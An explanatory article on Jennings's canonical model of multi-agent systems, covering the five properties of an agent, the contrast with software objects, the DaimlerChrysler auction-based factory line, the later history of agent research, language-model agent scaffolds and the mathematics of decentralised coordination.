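# The canonical agent-based model of multi-agent systems: identifiable, encapsulated, goal-directed agents and their interactions

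## What an agent and a multi-agent system are

In computer science, a multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact in a shared environment. An agent, loosely, is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions to reach a goal that somebody has set for it. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) give examples that range from personal email filters to air-traffic control. They trace the field to a 1980 workshop at MIT, where a group of AI researchers agreed to study how intelligent problem solvers coordinate and to leave to others the question of how to spread a computation over several processors. Today most people encounter the word "agent" as the name for software built around a language model, such as a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests.

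The standard model comes from Nicholas Jennings, a computer scientist then at the University of Southampton. In *On agent-based software engineering* (Jennings, 2000), he defined an agent so that he could argue for building large software systems out of agents. The model is called canonical because the caption to his diagram of it begins "Canonical view".

### The definition and its five parts

Jennings took his definition of an agent from a 1997 paper by Michael Wooldridge, a frequent co-author. The paper defines an agent as an "encapsulated computer system" that sits in some environment and can act there flexibly and autonomously to "meet its design objectives". Jennings then divided this definition into five properties. To illustrate them, suppose that a firm where Ana and Ben work gives every employee a calendar agent, a program that manages that person's diary.

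An agent has to be clearly identifiable, with well-defined boundaries and interfaces. Somebody who inspected the firm's computers could tell Ana's calendar agent apart from Ben's and say where it ends. Ana's appointments and preferences are inside her agent. The agent is "encapsulated", which means that Ben's agent cannot change them directly and can only send a message through the channel that Ana's agent provides.

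An agent is also situated in an environment, which it senses through sensors and changes through effectors. A robot may have cameras as sensors and wheels as effectors. A calendar agent's sensors are the commands that read the mail server and the company diary, and its effectors are the commands that send invitations and book rooms. Other agents count as part of the environment, so Ben's agent is part of the environment of Ana's agent. Jennings and colleagues contrast this with MYCIN, an early medical expert system that interacted with the world only through a user, who supplied the facts and received the advice.

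A designer builds an agent to achieve particular objectives. Ana's agent is meant to stop her appointments colliding and to keep her Friday afternoons free. Ana is its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The definition doesn't require the program to contain an explicit statement of its goal. The designer can instead build behaviour that serves the goal.

Autonomy means control over one's own internal state and behaviour. Jennings and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is hard to define and use it simply to mean that a system can act without direct intervention by humans or other agents. They note that other researchers reserve the word for systems that also learn from experience. In the simpler sense, an agent "decides" when the code that selects the action is inside its own boundary and uses its own information. Much ordinary software meets this requirement.

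Finally, the agent must be flexible, which means both reactive and proactive. It must respond in good time to changes around it and act in anticipation of future goals. (The 2000 article prints "reactive" twice, but its definition of the second makes clear that Jennings meant "proactive".) Ana's agent is reactive when it receives an email about her cancelled train and moves her ten o'clock meeting. It is proactive when it finds a board meeting three weeks away and blocks out a day for her to prepare.

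The flexibility requirement rules out the most systems. A thermostat senses and adjusts a room's temperature without human help, and xbiff, a small Unix program, displays an icon on its own when new mail arrives. Jennings and colleagues accept both as situated, autonomous systems but do not consider them agents, because neither can vary what it does in order to meet its objective.

### Agents and software objects

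Agents resemble the objects in object-oriented programming, which bundle data with the procedures, or methods, that work on it. Objects also have boundaries and interfaces, and a programmer can make an object's data private so that no other part of the program can access it directly. Agents and objects differ in who controls their behaviour. Once an object's method is public, any other object can call it at any time, and the object that owns the method carries it out. In this sense, Jennings wrote, objects are "totally obedient to one another".

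An agent decides whether to act on a request, whereas an object runs a public method whenever another part of the program calls it. Jennings and colleagues turned this into a slogan: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." Suppose the request is to put an hour's meeting in Ana's diary at three on Friday. With a calendar object, another part of the program calls the method for adding meetings, and the meeting is added. A calendar agent instead receives the request as a message from Ben's agent. It weighs the request against its objective of keeping Friday afternoons free, and may then accept, refuse, or offer Monday at ten instead.

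Objects can safely obey one another when one team designs them all, since they can then share a common goal. Obedience becomes a problem when different firms or individuals build the parts, because Ana's agent cannot assume that a request from Ben's agent is good for Ana.

The distinction between agents and objects is less sharp in code than in the slogan. A programmer could write a check into the add-meeting method so that it rejects meetings on Friday afternoons, and Jennings and colleagues concede that this would give the object a stronger kind of autonomy. They reply that the programmer has added this autonomy and the basic object model does not provide it. They say the same about flexible behaviour, which the object model does not cover. They also note that a standard object-oriented program has one thread of control for the whole system, while each agent has its own and keeps running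 whether or not anything calls on it. Teaching slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) summarise these differences by calling agents "objects with attitude".

With this concession, "agent" describes a way to organise software, which a builder can follow more or less closely. A program may come close to being an agent even if nobody set out to build one.

### The canonical view

A system can consist of a single agent. Jennings held that most problems call for several, because control, points of view or interests are already divided. Ana and Ben, for example, each want their own diary run their own way. His figure shows agents above a common environment. Each agent has a sphere of influence, the part of the environment that it can observe and affect. If two spheres include the same thing, such as the firm's only large meeting room, the two agents depend on each other even if they never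 exchange a message. The figure also shows the agents' interactions and organisational relationships.

Interactions between agents range from simple exchanges of information to requests to full negotiation. They differ from communication between ordinary programs in two ways. First, they take place at what the AI pioneer Allen Newell called the knowledge level, meaning they concern which goals to pursue, when, and who should pursue them, whereas a function call only passes values in a fixed form. Second, the agents settle the nature and scope of their interactions while the system is running, so the designer of Ana's agent need not have foreseen that Ben's agent would propose swapping rooms.

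An organisational relationship is a standing relation between agents that shapes those interactions. Two agents may be peers in a team, or one may manage the others, and a request from Ana's boss's agent will presumably carry more weight than one from Ben's agent. Because agents make their choices at run time, Jennings wanted the system to represent these relationships explicitly so that the agents can take them into account. The relationships change as the agents interact. Some last just long enough to deliver one service, and others are permanent.

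Two years earlier, Jennings and colleagues had described a multi-agent system more narrowly, as a loosely coupled network of problem solvers that work together on problems none of them could solve alone. They listed four characteristics: each agent has incomplete information or abilities, there is no global control, the data are spread out, and computation is asynchronous, so each agent runs at its own pace. The canonical view is more permissive. It does not require a shared problem, since under it competing interests are one reason to have several agents, and it allows for managers.

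### Where the definition stood among its rivals

Researchers had no agreed definition of an agent in the 1990s. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, repeated the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They thought that people could build useful systems without agreeing on a definition, but they feared that "agent" might become a "noise" term, so they distinguished two usages. Under the weak notion, an agent has autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Under the stronger notion, common among AI researchers, designers also conceive or build the system in terms normally kept for people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

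The 2000 definition stays close to the weak notion. Its one change is to move social ability, the capacity to interact with other agents and with humans, from the properties of the single agent to the account of interactions, so a program with no other agents to deal with can still qualify as an agent.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected about ten definitions and found no general agreement. One of them, from the leading AI textbook, defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They objected that if input is perception and output is action, every program qualifies. They instead defined an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. A payroll program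 does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits for someone to start it again. A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify. Franklin and Graesser accepted this, but granted that the class was too large to be of much use and proposed to define subclasses by adding further properties.

So the same thermostat is an agent in one paper and not in another, because only one of the definitions requires flexibility. It can also be unclear how many agents a system contains. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that tidies a Unix file system. It has four components: one moves through the file system, one compresses files, one backs them up, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the machine is busy. Each component satisfies their definition of an agent, and so does Sumpy as a whole, so they call it both an agent and a multi-agent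 system.

Jennings expected arguments of this kind ("Around the edges there will always be debate"). He offered his conditions as necessary but did not present them as sufficient, and others could add to them. A system must therefore have all five properties to be an agent in his sense, but it might also have to meet some further condition.

### How a present-day AI agent is put together

Classic agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans that programmers had written explicitly. In a language-model agent, most of the behaviour comes from what a neural network learned in training, which is hard to inspect. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that the field is redefining "agent" as a result, largely without saying so.

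An agent is built around a model, the trained network. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which an operator can load on many machines at once. A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It has no memory between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; it answers one prompt and stops. Its context is everything it has to go on in a given call, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Two instances of one model share every weight but perhaps nothing else. For example, one may be halfway through Ana's diary while the other works on Ben's.

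A scaffold, the software around a model, turns the model into an agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list its usual parts: software that converts the model's output into actions, software that feeds observations back to the model, connections to tools, some way to remember and plan, and often a set routine for reasoning. A tool is anything the agent uses to interact with what is outside it, such as a web search, a database or a program that runs code.

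Suppose Ana asks her agent, now built on a language model, to find an hour with Ben next week. The scaffold combines its standing instructions, a description of each tool and Ana's sentence into a context, which it sends to the model. The model cannot read a diary itself, so it outputs a request for the diary-reading tool as text in a fixed format. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool request or the scaffold's rules end the run. Anything that should outlast the run has to be stored outside the model, where the scaffold can retrieve it for a later context.

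Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent from a workflow, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model only carries out some of them. A workflow may contain several language models and still not be an agent.

The vocabulary here is also unsettled. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and context given to the model, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and executes its requests. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and the model together. This is sensible because two products with the same model can behave quite differently, and a new model in an old harness also makes a different agent.

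Several such agents can work on one job. In the most common arrangement, an orchestrator divides the task and hands the parts to sub-agents. Unlike a tool, a sub-agent can reason about its part, use tools and call sub-agents of its own. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a custom sub-agent is defined in a short text file with a name, a description and some instructions. When the main conversation delegates a task to it, the sub-agent works in its own context, with its own tools and permissions, and returns only a summary. It runs on the same model as that conversation unless the user chooses otherwise. Anthropic also offers agent teams, whose members message one another directly. Reid and colleagues describe swarms, which have no central control, and looser networks in which, for example, a personnel agent, a finance agent and an IT agent each handle an ongoing task and coordinate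 when their work overlaps. Ana's and Ben's calendars are closest to these looser networks.

Some researchers doubt that most teams of language-model agents are multi-agent systems in the older sense. Others question whether agents are the right starting point, or whether an agent's boundary exists independently of the observer who draws it. For the AI systems now in use, the main questions are whether agents can be told apart when many of them share one set of weights, whether the boundaries between them hold, and whether they pursue the goals people gave them. It also matters whether overseeing every agent amounts to overseeing the system.

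## The case for building systems out of bounded, goal-directed agents

In a 2000 article, Jennings defended two claims. His Adequacy Hypothesis is that agents can significantly improve people's ability to model, design and build complex, distributed software. His Establishment Hypothesis is a forecast that the approach will "succeed as a mainstream software engineering paradigm". He argued for adequacy by comparing the known features of complex systems with those of agents, treating the closeness of the match as evidence for or against agents.

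### Simon's account of complex systems

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued in *The architecture of complexity* (1962) that complex systems are often hierarchical. A system has subsystems, which have subsystems of their own, down to some elementary level. A firm, for example, has divisions, which have departments, which employ people. Hierarchy in this sense means nesting, and doesn't require anyone at the top to give orders.

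Jennings states that in such a system, interactions within a subsystem are typically at least ten times as frequent as those between subsystems, and also more predictable. *Complex systems* (2011) explains that Simon called a system decomposable in the limiting case where its behaviour is just the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts. Simon called real systems nearly decomposable. For example, an auditor can study a firm's accounts department almost in isolation, but not entirely, because it has to agree on its figures with the sales department every month.

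Simon illustrated the advantage of nesting with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. The telephone keeps interrupting them. Whenever Tempus answers it, his unfinished watch falls apart and he starts again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and then joins these ten at a time. Each watch takes her 111 small assemblies, and an interruption destroys only the one she is working on.

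Suppose that the telephone interrupts with probability *p* = 0.01 each time a watchmaker tries to add a part. Adding *n* parts in a row without interruption takes an average of ((1 − *p*)^−*n* − 1)/*p* attempts. For Tempus, *n* is 1,000, which gives about 2.3 million attempts per watch. For Hora, *n* is 10, and 111 such assemblies take about 1,170 attempts, so she works roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's own answer was 4,000. According to study questions from MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch spotted that his calculation was wrong, though only by a factor of two. Jennings adopted Simon's general point that complex systems develop faster when they pass through stable intermediate forms.

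Some systems do not nest neatly. *Complex systems* gives the example of trade unions and corporate lobby groups, which influence a democracy's politics without being contained in the state and also act in systems outside it. Jennings's argument does not require neat nesting. He preferred the neutral word "organisation" to "hierarchy" and allowed for peers, teams and relationships that change over time.

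### From complexity to agents

Grady Booch, a software engineer known for his work on object-oriented design, identified three tools for handling complexity. Decomposition divides a problem into pieces that a designer can deal with in relative isolation. Abstraction gives the designer a simplified model that keeps some details and omits others. Organisation, which Booch called hierarchy, means identifying and managing the relationships between components so a designer can treat a group of them as one unit.

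Jennings matched each part of this picture to agents. The components of a subsystem correspond to agents, and the subsystem to a team of agents with a collective goal. Interactions between components correspond to requests and negotiations, and the changing connections between components correspond to explicit organisational relationships. In Ana's firm, the sales department's calendar agents would form one subsystem. They exchange messages with each other all day, while an agent that allocates meeting rooms can treat the whole department as one customer.

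So far, the match supports any modular design, including one made of objects. Jennings needed two more premises to argue for autonomous agents. The first is that complex systems have several centres of control. He quotes Bertrand Meyer, an expert on object-oriented programming: "real systems have no top". If each component has its own thread of control and chooses its own actions, it can respond to its own situation, and no central program has to keep track of everything. The second is that designers cannot foresee every interaction in a complex system, so the components have to decide on some of them at run time. Developers can also build an agent or a team of agents separately and add it to a system that already works, much as Hora adds a subassembly.

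The argument makes agents look like a natural way to describe complex systems, but as Jennings conceded, it does not show that programmers who use them finish sooner or make fewer mistakes. He wrote that the most compelling argument would be measurements of productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance, but "such data simply does not exist" for agents or for the other new methods of the time. Aylett, Brazier and colleagues (1998) explain in *Agent Systems and Applications*, the report of a panel that included Jennings, that developers would have to build the same system again in the best alternative way to measure the benefit, and they almost never have the resources.

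The panel also thought agents belong only where a problem requires both distribution and intelligence. A payroll system usually needs neither, and if a look-up table at each node of a network would solve the problem, agents are excessive. Aylett and colleagues mention an agent-based temperature control system that critics judged inferior to a single controller, but add that even an inferior multi-agent solution might be justifiable if the system had more than one owner. Similarly, *Agent orientation in software engineering* (Weiß, 2001) recommends agents for applications that need sophisticated coordination and have many components, which designers cannot all know in advance or fully control. The case is therefore strongest where nobody is in a position to run a central controller, which is usually not true of a factory, Jennings's main example.

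### A factory without a daily schedule

The factory makes goods to individual order, such as cars built to a customer's specification. Parts of several types pass through nine machines, some of which work on a single part while others join parts together. Planners normally compute a schedule for the whole factory, typically for one day, which fixes when each part leaves the store, which machines it visits and what they do to it. If a machine breaks down or an operation takes too long, the plant's controller must either have a new schedule computed or use the old one as a rough guide.

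In the agent-based version, every part and every machine has an agent. A part's agent aims to get the part to the end of the line with all its operations done. A machine's agent aims to maximise throughput, and it decides which parts to accept and in what order. The order of work results from negotiations between the part and machine agents, not from a schedule drawn up in advance.

Suppose a door and a car body have to reach a joining machine at the same time. If the door is delayed, its agent tells the body's agent and they agree on a new time. If a faulty operation ruins the door, the rest of the team negotiates to find another door. When a machine fails, the agents of the waiting parts can switch to another machine that performs the same operation, if the factory has one. Once the door and body are joined, their agents negotiate with later machines as a single unit, which leaves fewer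 items to consider.

Jennings reported that several companies had deployed systems of this kind and had gained both throughput and robustness, but he gave no figures.

### Production 2000+

Figures are available for a cylinder-head production line that DaimlerChrysler built at its engine plant in Stuttgart-Untertürkheim. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) describes the line's control system. Apress, which lists a later book on the subject by Bussmann, Jennings and Wooldridge on its website, calls the system probably the first full-scale industrial one of its kind. Jennings said that discussions with Bussmann and others inspired his factory example.

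The line, called Production 2000+, was designed so that at least two machines could perform each operation and parallel conveyors let a workpiece pass an occupied machine or return to it later. Each workpiece, machine and conveyor switch had its own agent. The agents allocated work by auction, using a version of the Contract Net, a protocol in which one agent announces a task and awards it to the best bidder.

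An auction starts when a workpiece enters the line or leaves a machine. The workpiece's agent announces the remaining operations, and a machine's agent bids if its machine can perform the next one and has room. A machine has room if *P*, the sum of *P*_in and *P*_out, is below a fixed limit. *P*_in is the number of workpieces that have chosen the machine and still await processing, and *P*_out is the number that it has finished but that have not yet found their next machine. The bid states *P* and the sequence of upcoming operations that the machine can perform. The workpiece's agent picks the bid with the smallest *P* and breaks ties by the number of operations.

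This rule also handles breakdowns. The agent of a machine that has just failed may go on bidding, because a bid concerns future work and the designers chose to ignore short stoppages. But workpieces no longer leave the machine, so *P* rises, other machines' bids become better by comparison, and the agent stops bidding when *P* reaches its limit. New workpieces then go to other machines without anyone computing a new schedule. A blockage further down the line has a similar effect. Finished workpieces accumulate in *P*_out, the machine stops accepting new ones, and the machines that feed it fill up in turn until the loader at the start of the line slows down.

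Bussmann and Schild simulated 36 machines for 63 hours, using real product types and cycle times and fault patterns taken from existing machines. The agent-based system finished 70.54 workpieces an hour, or 99.7% of the theoretical optimum of 70.73. DaimlerChrysler's existing lines reached at most 75% of their theoretical throughput. In 1999 the company installed a smaller version beside an existing line, and performance tests there agreed with the simulations. This version ran for five years, until the cylinder head it was making went out of production.

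The gap between 75% and 99.7% does not measure the benefit of agents alone, because the new line also had interchangeable machines and more flexible conveyors, which might have raised output under a central scheduler too. Shaw and Whinston made a more direct comparison in 1980s simulations in which work cells bid for randomly generated tasks. Bidding beat a central scheduler every time, because the cells had current information about themselves while the scheduler worked from a copy. That advantage would shrink if the central copy were kept up to date. The 99.7% also does not apply to goods made to individual order, the case Jennings had in mind. Bussmann and Schild simulated a process in which every product was different and found the performance satisfactory, but they could not calculate the optimum for comparison.

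The agents worked well, but DaimlerChrysler never installed a second line of this type. It would have had to pay for the flexibility upfront and would have benefited only if its products changed. In practice, a single line rarely made more than two or three major variants at a time, so the company had little use for that flexibility. Cheaper equipment with overhead loaders also brought similar productivity gains.

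The line also does not test agents with different owners. Bussmann and Schild chose a very simple auction because one authority designs all the agents in a factory, so the agents have little self-interest and no reason to bid untruthfully. Agents that belong to competing firms would have a reason to bid untruthfully.

### The price of predictability

Jennings saw two inherent drawbacks in the approach. The interactions are unpredictable, because each agent chooses which others to contact and how to answer requests. The system may also show emergent behaviour, which Jennings thought was extremely difficult and sometimes impossible to predict from the behaviour of individual agents.

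Deadlock is a simple example. Suppose two machines on the DaimlerChrysler line are full, and each holds a finished workpiece that only the other can process next. Each machine's agent correctly refuses new work, and both machines stop. An engineer who inspected either agent alone would find no fault.

Bussmann and Schild prevented this by tightening the protocol. They divided the permitted routes into a main flow, which contains no loops, and a minor flow that runs back against it. A full machine's agent now bids anyway but attaches a warning. A workpiece's agent may accept such a bid only if no machine ahead of the workpiece in the main flow has bid and every bid it has received carries a warning. The full machine must then take the workpiece, even if this exceeds its limit.

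They proved that deadlock cannot occur under these rules. A full machine can now hold up only workpieces that would reach it along the main flow. For machines to block one another in a circle, the main flow would have to contain a loop, and by definition it has none. They also proved that the machines in a loop never exceed their combined limit, even if one of them exceeds its own, provided each loop has a single point of entry. The auction still did not guarantee that every workpiece would eventually win a machine, so the installed system needed an additional fairness mechanism.

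A protocol whose properties designers can prove is one of the short-term remedies that Jennings listed. Designers can also fix the organisation in advance or limit what the agents may negotiate about. He warned that all of these "limit the power of the agent-based approach", and his factory example makes it possible to work out how:

- Under a fixed protocol, agents can make only the kinds of agreement that its author foresaw. The auction has no message with which one workpiece's agent could offer another its place at a machine.
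- In a preset organisation, a team that loses its door cannot recruit a new member.
- If designers restrict what agents may negotiate about, a door and a car body may be unable to agree on a later meeting time.

Weiß counts self-organisation and robustness among the advantages at risk. These are much of the reason for using agents, so a designer who makes the system more predictable gives up flexibility that made agents worth using.

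### The social level

Jennings hoped for a longer-term solution that would let people predict a system's behaviour without studying every agent's code. His model for this was Newell's knowledge level, at which an observer describes a single agent by its goals, possible actions and knowledge. One law governs behaviour at that level, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

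Jennings proposed a social level above this one, at which an observer describes a whole organisation. Its components are the agents, the channels through which they interact, the dependencies between them and their organisational relationships. Roles and rules determine how these fit together. The corresponding law, the principle of organisational rationality, is that the organisation's behaviour depends on how the agents carry out their roles and how far they keep to the rules. It also covers when agents may make commitments to one another, when they can break them, and how they must then compensate.

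Suppose Ana's firm has a rule that only managers' agents may move a booked meeting. A social-level description would specify the circumstances in which Ben's agent will break the rule, and whether it then has to find Ana another time.

Jennings's principle is less informative than Newell's. Newell's principle lets an observer predict what an agent will do from its goals and knowledge. To use Jennings's principle, the observer must know how far the agents comply, but the principle provides no way to calculate this. If compliance depends on what is inside each agent, the observer still has to look there. Jennings called his proposal preliminary and expected others to revise it. It had a practical counterpart in Gaia, a design method he developed with Wooldridge and David Kinny, in which designers define a system by its roles, interactions and obligations.

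### What became of the two hypotheses

Jennings expected agents to become mainstream for two reasons. First, programming languages had moved from the concepts of the machine towards those of the problem, and their building blocks had become more self-contained, so agents seemed the natural next step after objects. Programmers could also wrap an old program in an agent's interface and keep using it. Second, he thought that open networks such as the Internet required agents, because software from many owners interacts there and no single organisation is in control.

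The forecast did not come true in the following decade. *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies*, a 2008 review, found strong industrial involvement but concluded that industry had not yet used the technology's full potential. In a workshop volume edited by Weyns and Müller (2011), *Pre-Proceedings of AOSE'2011*, Benjamin Hirsch, Tina Balke and Marco Lützenberger counted application papers at AAMAS, the field's main conference. They found 13 among the 127 full papers accepted in 2006 and 8 among 127 in 2011. These counts are weak evidence about industry because, as the three complained, reviewers at research conferences often reject such papers.

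In 2012 researchers looked for deployed systems through an open call and a search of conference papers, and found 152 applications. Of these, 46 were or had been in operational use, 55 had been tested with live data, and 46 were prototypes that had never been deployed. The mature systems were concentrated in telecommunications, logistics and manufacturing. Four of eight showcase projects from the mid-2000s were still in operation. Still, 46 operational systems in about twelve years is a small number for an approach that was expected to become mainstream.

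Such a count can miss systems whose owners do not use the word "agent". Several researchers nominated Google's automated bidding for advertisers, but the Google engineers responsible for it never replied. Others nominated an office assistant from the research institute SRI, part of a wider project that supplied some of the technology behind Apple's Siri. A senior scientist at SRI replied that he or she did not consider any of the project's deployed components a multi-agent system. Agents may have succeeded under other names, but it is equally possible that engineers arrived at similar designs without needing the theory.

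Wooldridge (2014) was still optimistic in a foreword to a collection on agent-oriented software engineering, calling the volume a milestone in a continuing story. Dignum and Dignum (2020), two veterans of the field, were much harsher. They wrote in *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* that agents had not delivered on their promise in electronic commerce, web services, serious games or social simulation, and that very few real applications were available.

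They gave two main causes. People outside the field had no agent platform they could readily use, whereas anybody could download deep-learning software and start on a problem. Agent designs also left out essential features of the problems. For example, video-game characters seemed an ideal application, but the standard theories covered deliberation about goals, not how to move a body through a virtual world.

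Dignum and Dignum's account is especially damaging to the argument from open networks, where agents were supposed to meet strangers and decide for themselves whether to cooperate. They report that developers usually wrote all the agents from scratch for one particular system, and that work on agents that could decide whether and how to join an existing system never got beyond proofs of concept. The Internet grew enormously without the kind of agent Jennings thought it needed.

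Agents then returned with language models. In his conference keynote *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) said that these models have given "new life to our old dream" of a team of experts who together solve a problem that none could solve alone. He pointed to the many new agent frameworks and to two fast-spreading standards: MCP, which connects models to tools and data, and A2A, which connects agents to one another. He also said that Google DeepMind's co-Scientist, a system for scientific research, is structured exactly as his field envisaged decades ago.

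This partly confirms the Establishment Hypothesis, though about two decades late and by a different route. Developers now have the easily available software that Dignum and Dignum complained was missing, and common standards at least address the problem of connecting agents built by different people. But agents spread because training produced models capable of flexible behaviour that programmers had struggled to write by hand. Jennings had expected them to spread as the next step in software engineering, with programmers explicitly designing their goals and interactions.

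The Adequacy Hypothesis is harder to judge. The DaimlerChrysler line shows that engineers can build a demanding industrial system out of agents and prove useful things about it. Jennings made the stronger claim that agents significantly improve people's ability to build such systems. He had no comparison with other methods in 2000, and neither the factory results nor the counts of applications provide one. The new popularity of agents doesn't provide one either, since much of the improvement may come from the models themselves.

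Some of the field's older work may still be useful. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) argues that agentic AI systems need explicit models of cognition, cooperation and governance, and that multi-agent research already has the tools for them. It recommends architectures built on beliefs, desires and intentions; communication protocols; models of institutions; and mechanism design, the branch of game theory about writing rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome. Jennings suggested several of these tools in 2000 as ways to make agents more predictable.

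## How separate agents coordinate

Agents control their own behaviour, so another program can't coordinate them by calling their methods. If Ana's and Ben's calendars were ordinary objects rather than agents, a third program could put a meeting into both this way. Jennings expected coordination to be "handled bottom-up through inter-agent interaction". To get something from another agent, an agent has to send a message, make a promise, offer an incentive or change their shared environment.

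### The model in mathematics

Researchers often describe such a system as a partially observable stochastic game, which extends the mathematics of decision-making under uncertainty from one decision-maker to several. Most parts of the game correspond to something in the canonical view.

| Symbol | Meaning | Counterpart in the canonical view |
|---|---|---|
| *I* = {1, …, *n*} | the fixed set of agents | identifiability: every agent has its own index |
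| *S* | the possible states of the environment | the shared environment |
| *A*ᵢ | the actions open to agent *i* | its effectors |
| Ωᵢ | the observations that agent *i* can receive | its sensors |
| πᵢ | agent *i*'s policy, the rule by which it chooses actions | encapsulation and autonomy |
| *R*ᵢ | agent *i*'s reward | its design objective |
| *T* | the probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | overlapping spheres of influence |
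| *O* | the probability of each set of observations, given the new state and the actions that led to it | each agent's partial view |

The game runs in steps. At step *t*, agent *i* receives an observation *o*ᵢ(*t*) and chooses the action

*a*ᵢ(*t*) = πᵢ(*o*ᵢ(1), …, *o*ᵢ(*t*)).

The actions of all the agents then determine each agent's reward and, through *T*, the probability of each next state. Each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, which depends on the other agents' policies as well as its own.

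The formula for the action expresses encapsulation because its inputs are only agent *i*'s own observations, not the contents of another agent's memory. Ben's agent can therefore influence Ana's only by changing what her agent observes or the reward it receives. A message is an action by the sender that produces an observation for the receiver, and a promise is a message about the sender's own future policy. A payment or a penalty changes the reward. Agents can also coordinate through traces in the environment, as when Ben's agent books the meeting room, which Ana's agent then finds taken.

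The mathematics omits parts of the canonical view. Any rule counts as a policy, so a thermostat is an agent here, although it wasn't one for Jennings. No symbol represents organisational relationships, so a modeller has to build them into the rewards or the policies. The set of agents *I* is fixed, so no agent can join, leave or copy itself during the game.

### Sensible choices that do not fit together

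Suppose Ana and Ben need to meet, and their agents must each choose a day at the same time without communicating. Ana prefers Monday and Ben prefers Tuesday. A meeting is worth 3 to a person on their preferred day and 2 on the other. If the agents choose different days, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each cell gives Ana's payoff and then Ben's.

| | Ben's agent chooses Monday | Ben's agent chooses Tuesday |
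|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent chooses Monday** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana's agent chooses Tuesday** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If each agent chooses the day its own principal prefers, the meeting does not happen and both get 0. The same happens if each chooses the day the other principal prefers, because Ana's agent then chooses Tuesday and Ben's chooses Monday.

The agents could also choose at random. In the game's one equilibrium where both randomise, each agent chooses its principal's preferred day with probability 3/5, and neither could do better by changing its own probabilities. They agree with probability 2 × (3/5 × 2/5) = 12/25, and each person gets 1.2 on average. Ana and Ben would both be better off if one of them always gave way.

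A single message solves the problem. Once Ana's agent has announced Monday and Ben's agent believes it, Ben gets 2 from Monday and 0 from Tuesday, so his agent chooses Monday. Ana's agent then has no reason to go back on its announcement. A standing rule that the more senior person's day wins would work just as well without a message.

Agents need more than messages to coordinate when one of them can gain by breaking its word. Suppose Ben's agent gives up a room today because Ana's agent promises to give one up next week. By next week Ana will already have benefited, and keeping the promise would only mean giving up a room. Ben's agent therefore needs a reason to expect Ana's agent to keep its promise, such as a penalty, a reputation that Ana's agent would lose, or a rule of the firm.

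### How hard decentralised control is

Coordination can be difficult even when agents want the same thing. When they share one reward function, the model becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or DEC-POMDP. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) treats the ordinary POMDP as the special case with one agent.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions five times, and receives one of two possible observations between each choice and the next. Its policy specifies an action for every possible history of observations. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such histories, so the agent has 2³¹ possible policies, or about two billion. Two such agents have 2⁶² possible pairs of policies, about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. With one more step, there are 2¹²⁶ pairs, about 8.5 × 10³⁷.

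A single agent can avoid most of this work. It can compress everything it has seen into a probability for each state of the environment and choose its next action from those probabilities alone. In a DEC-POMDP, such probabilities are generally not enough. Ana's agent must also consider what Ben's agent has seen, because this affects what Ben's agent will do, and Ben's agent is acting on its own guess about what Ana's agent has seen.

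Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that dividing control among agents with partial observations can make planning much harder. They studied how hard it is to decide whether some set of policies reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps. For one agent that sees the full state, a computer can do this in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent with partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Most computer scientists believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. For two or more agents with partial observations, the problem is NEXP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), the online copy of an earlier conference version of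 the work, points out that NEXP-complete problems have been proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm. In practice, an exact solution may take doubly exponential time.

The result concerns a planner who knows the whole model and computes every agent's policy in advance, so only the execution is decentralised. The difficulty therefore remains even if one company designs all the agents and none of them is selfish.

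Bernstein and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Jennings's claim that decentralisation reduces a system's control complexity. Jennings used "complexity" in a general sense, to mean that no central program has to keep track of everything, and said explicitly that he did not mean computational complexity. The theorem is about how hard it is to find the best possible policies. An engineer who needs only adequate ones can ignore much of that difficulty, as DaimlerChrysler's engineers did with a simple rule about the shortest queue. The theorem also describes the worst case, and many particular systems are easier.

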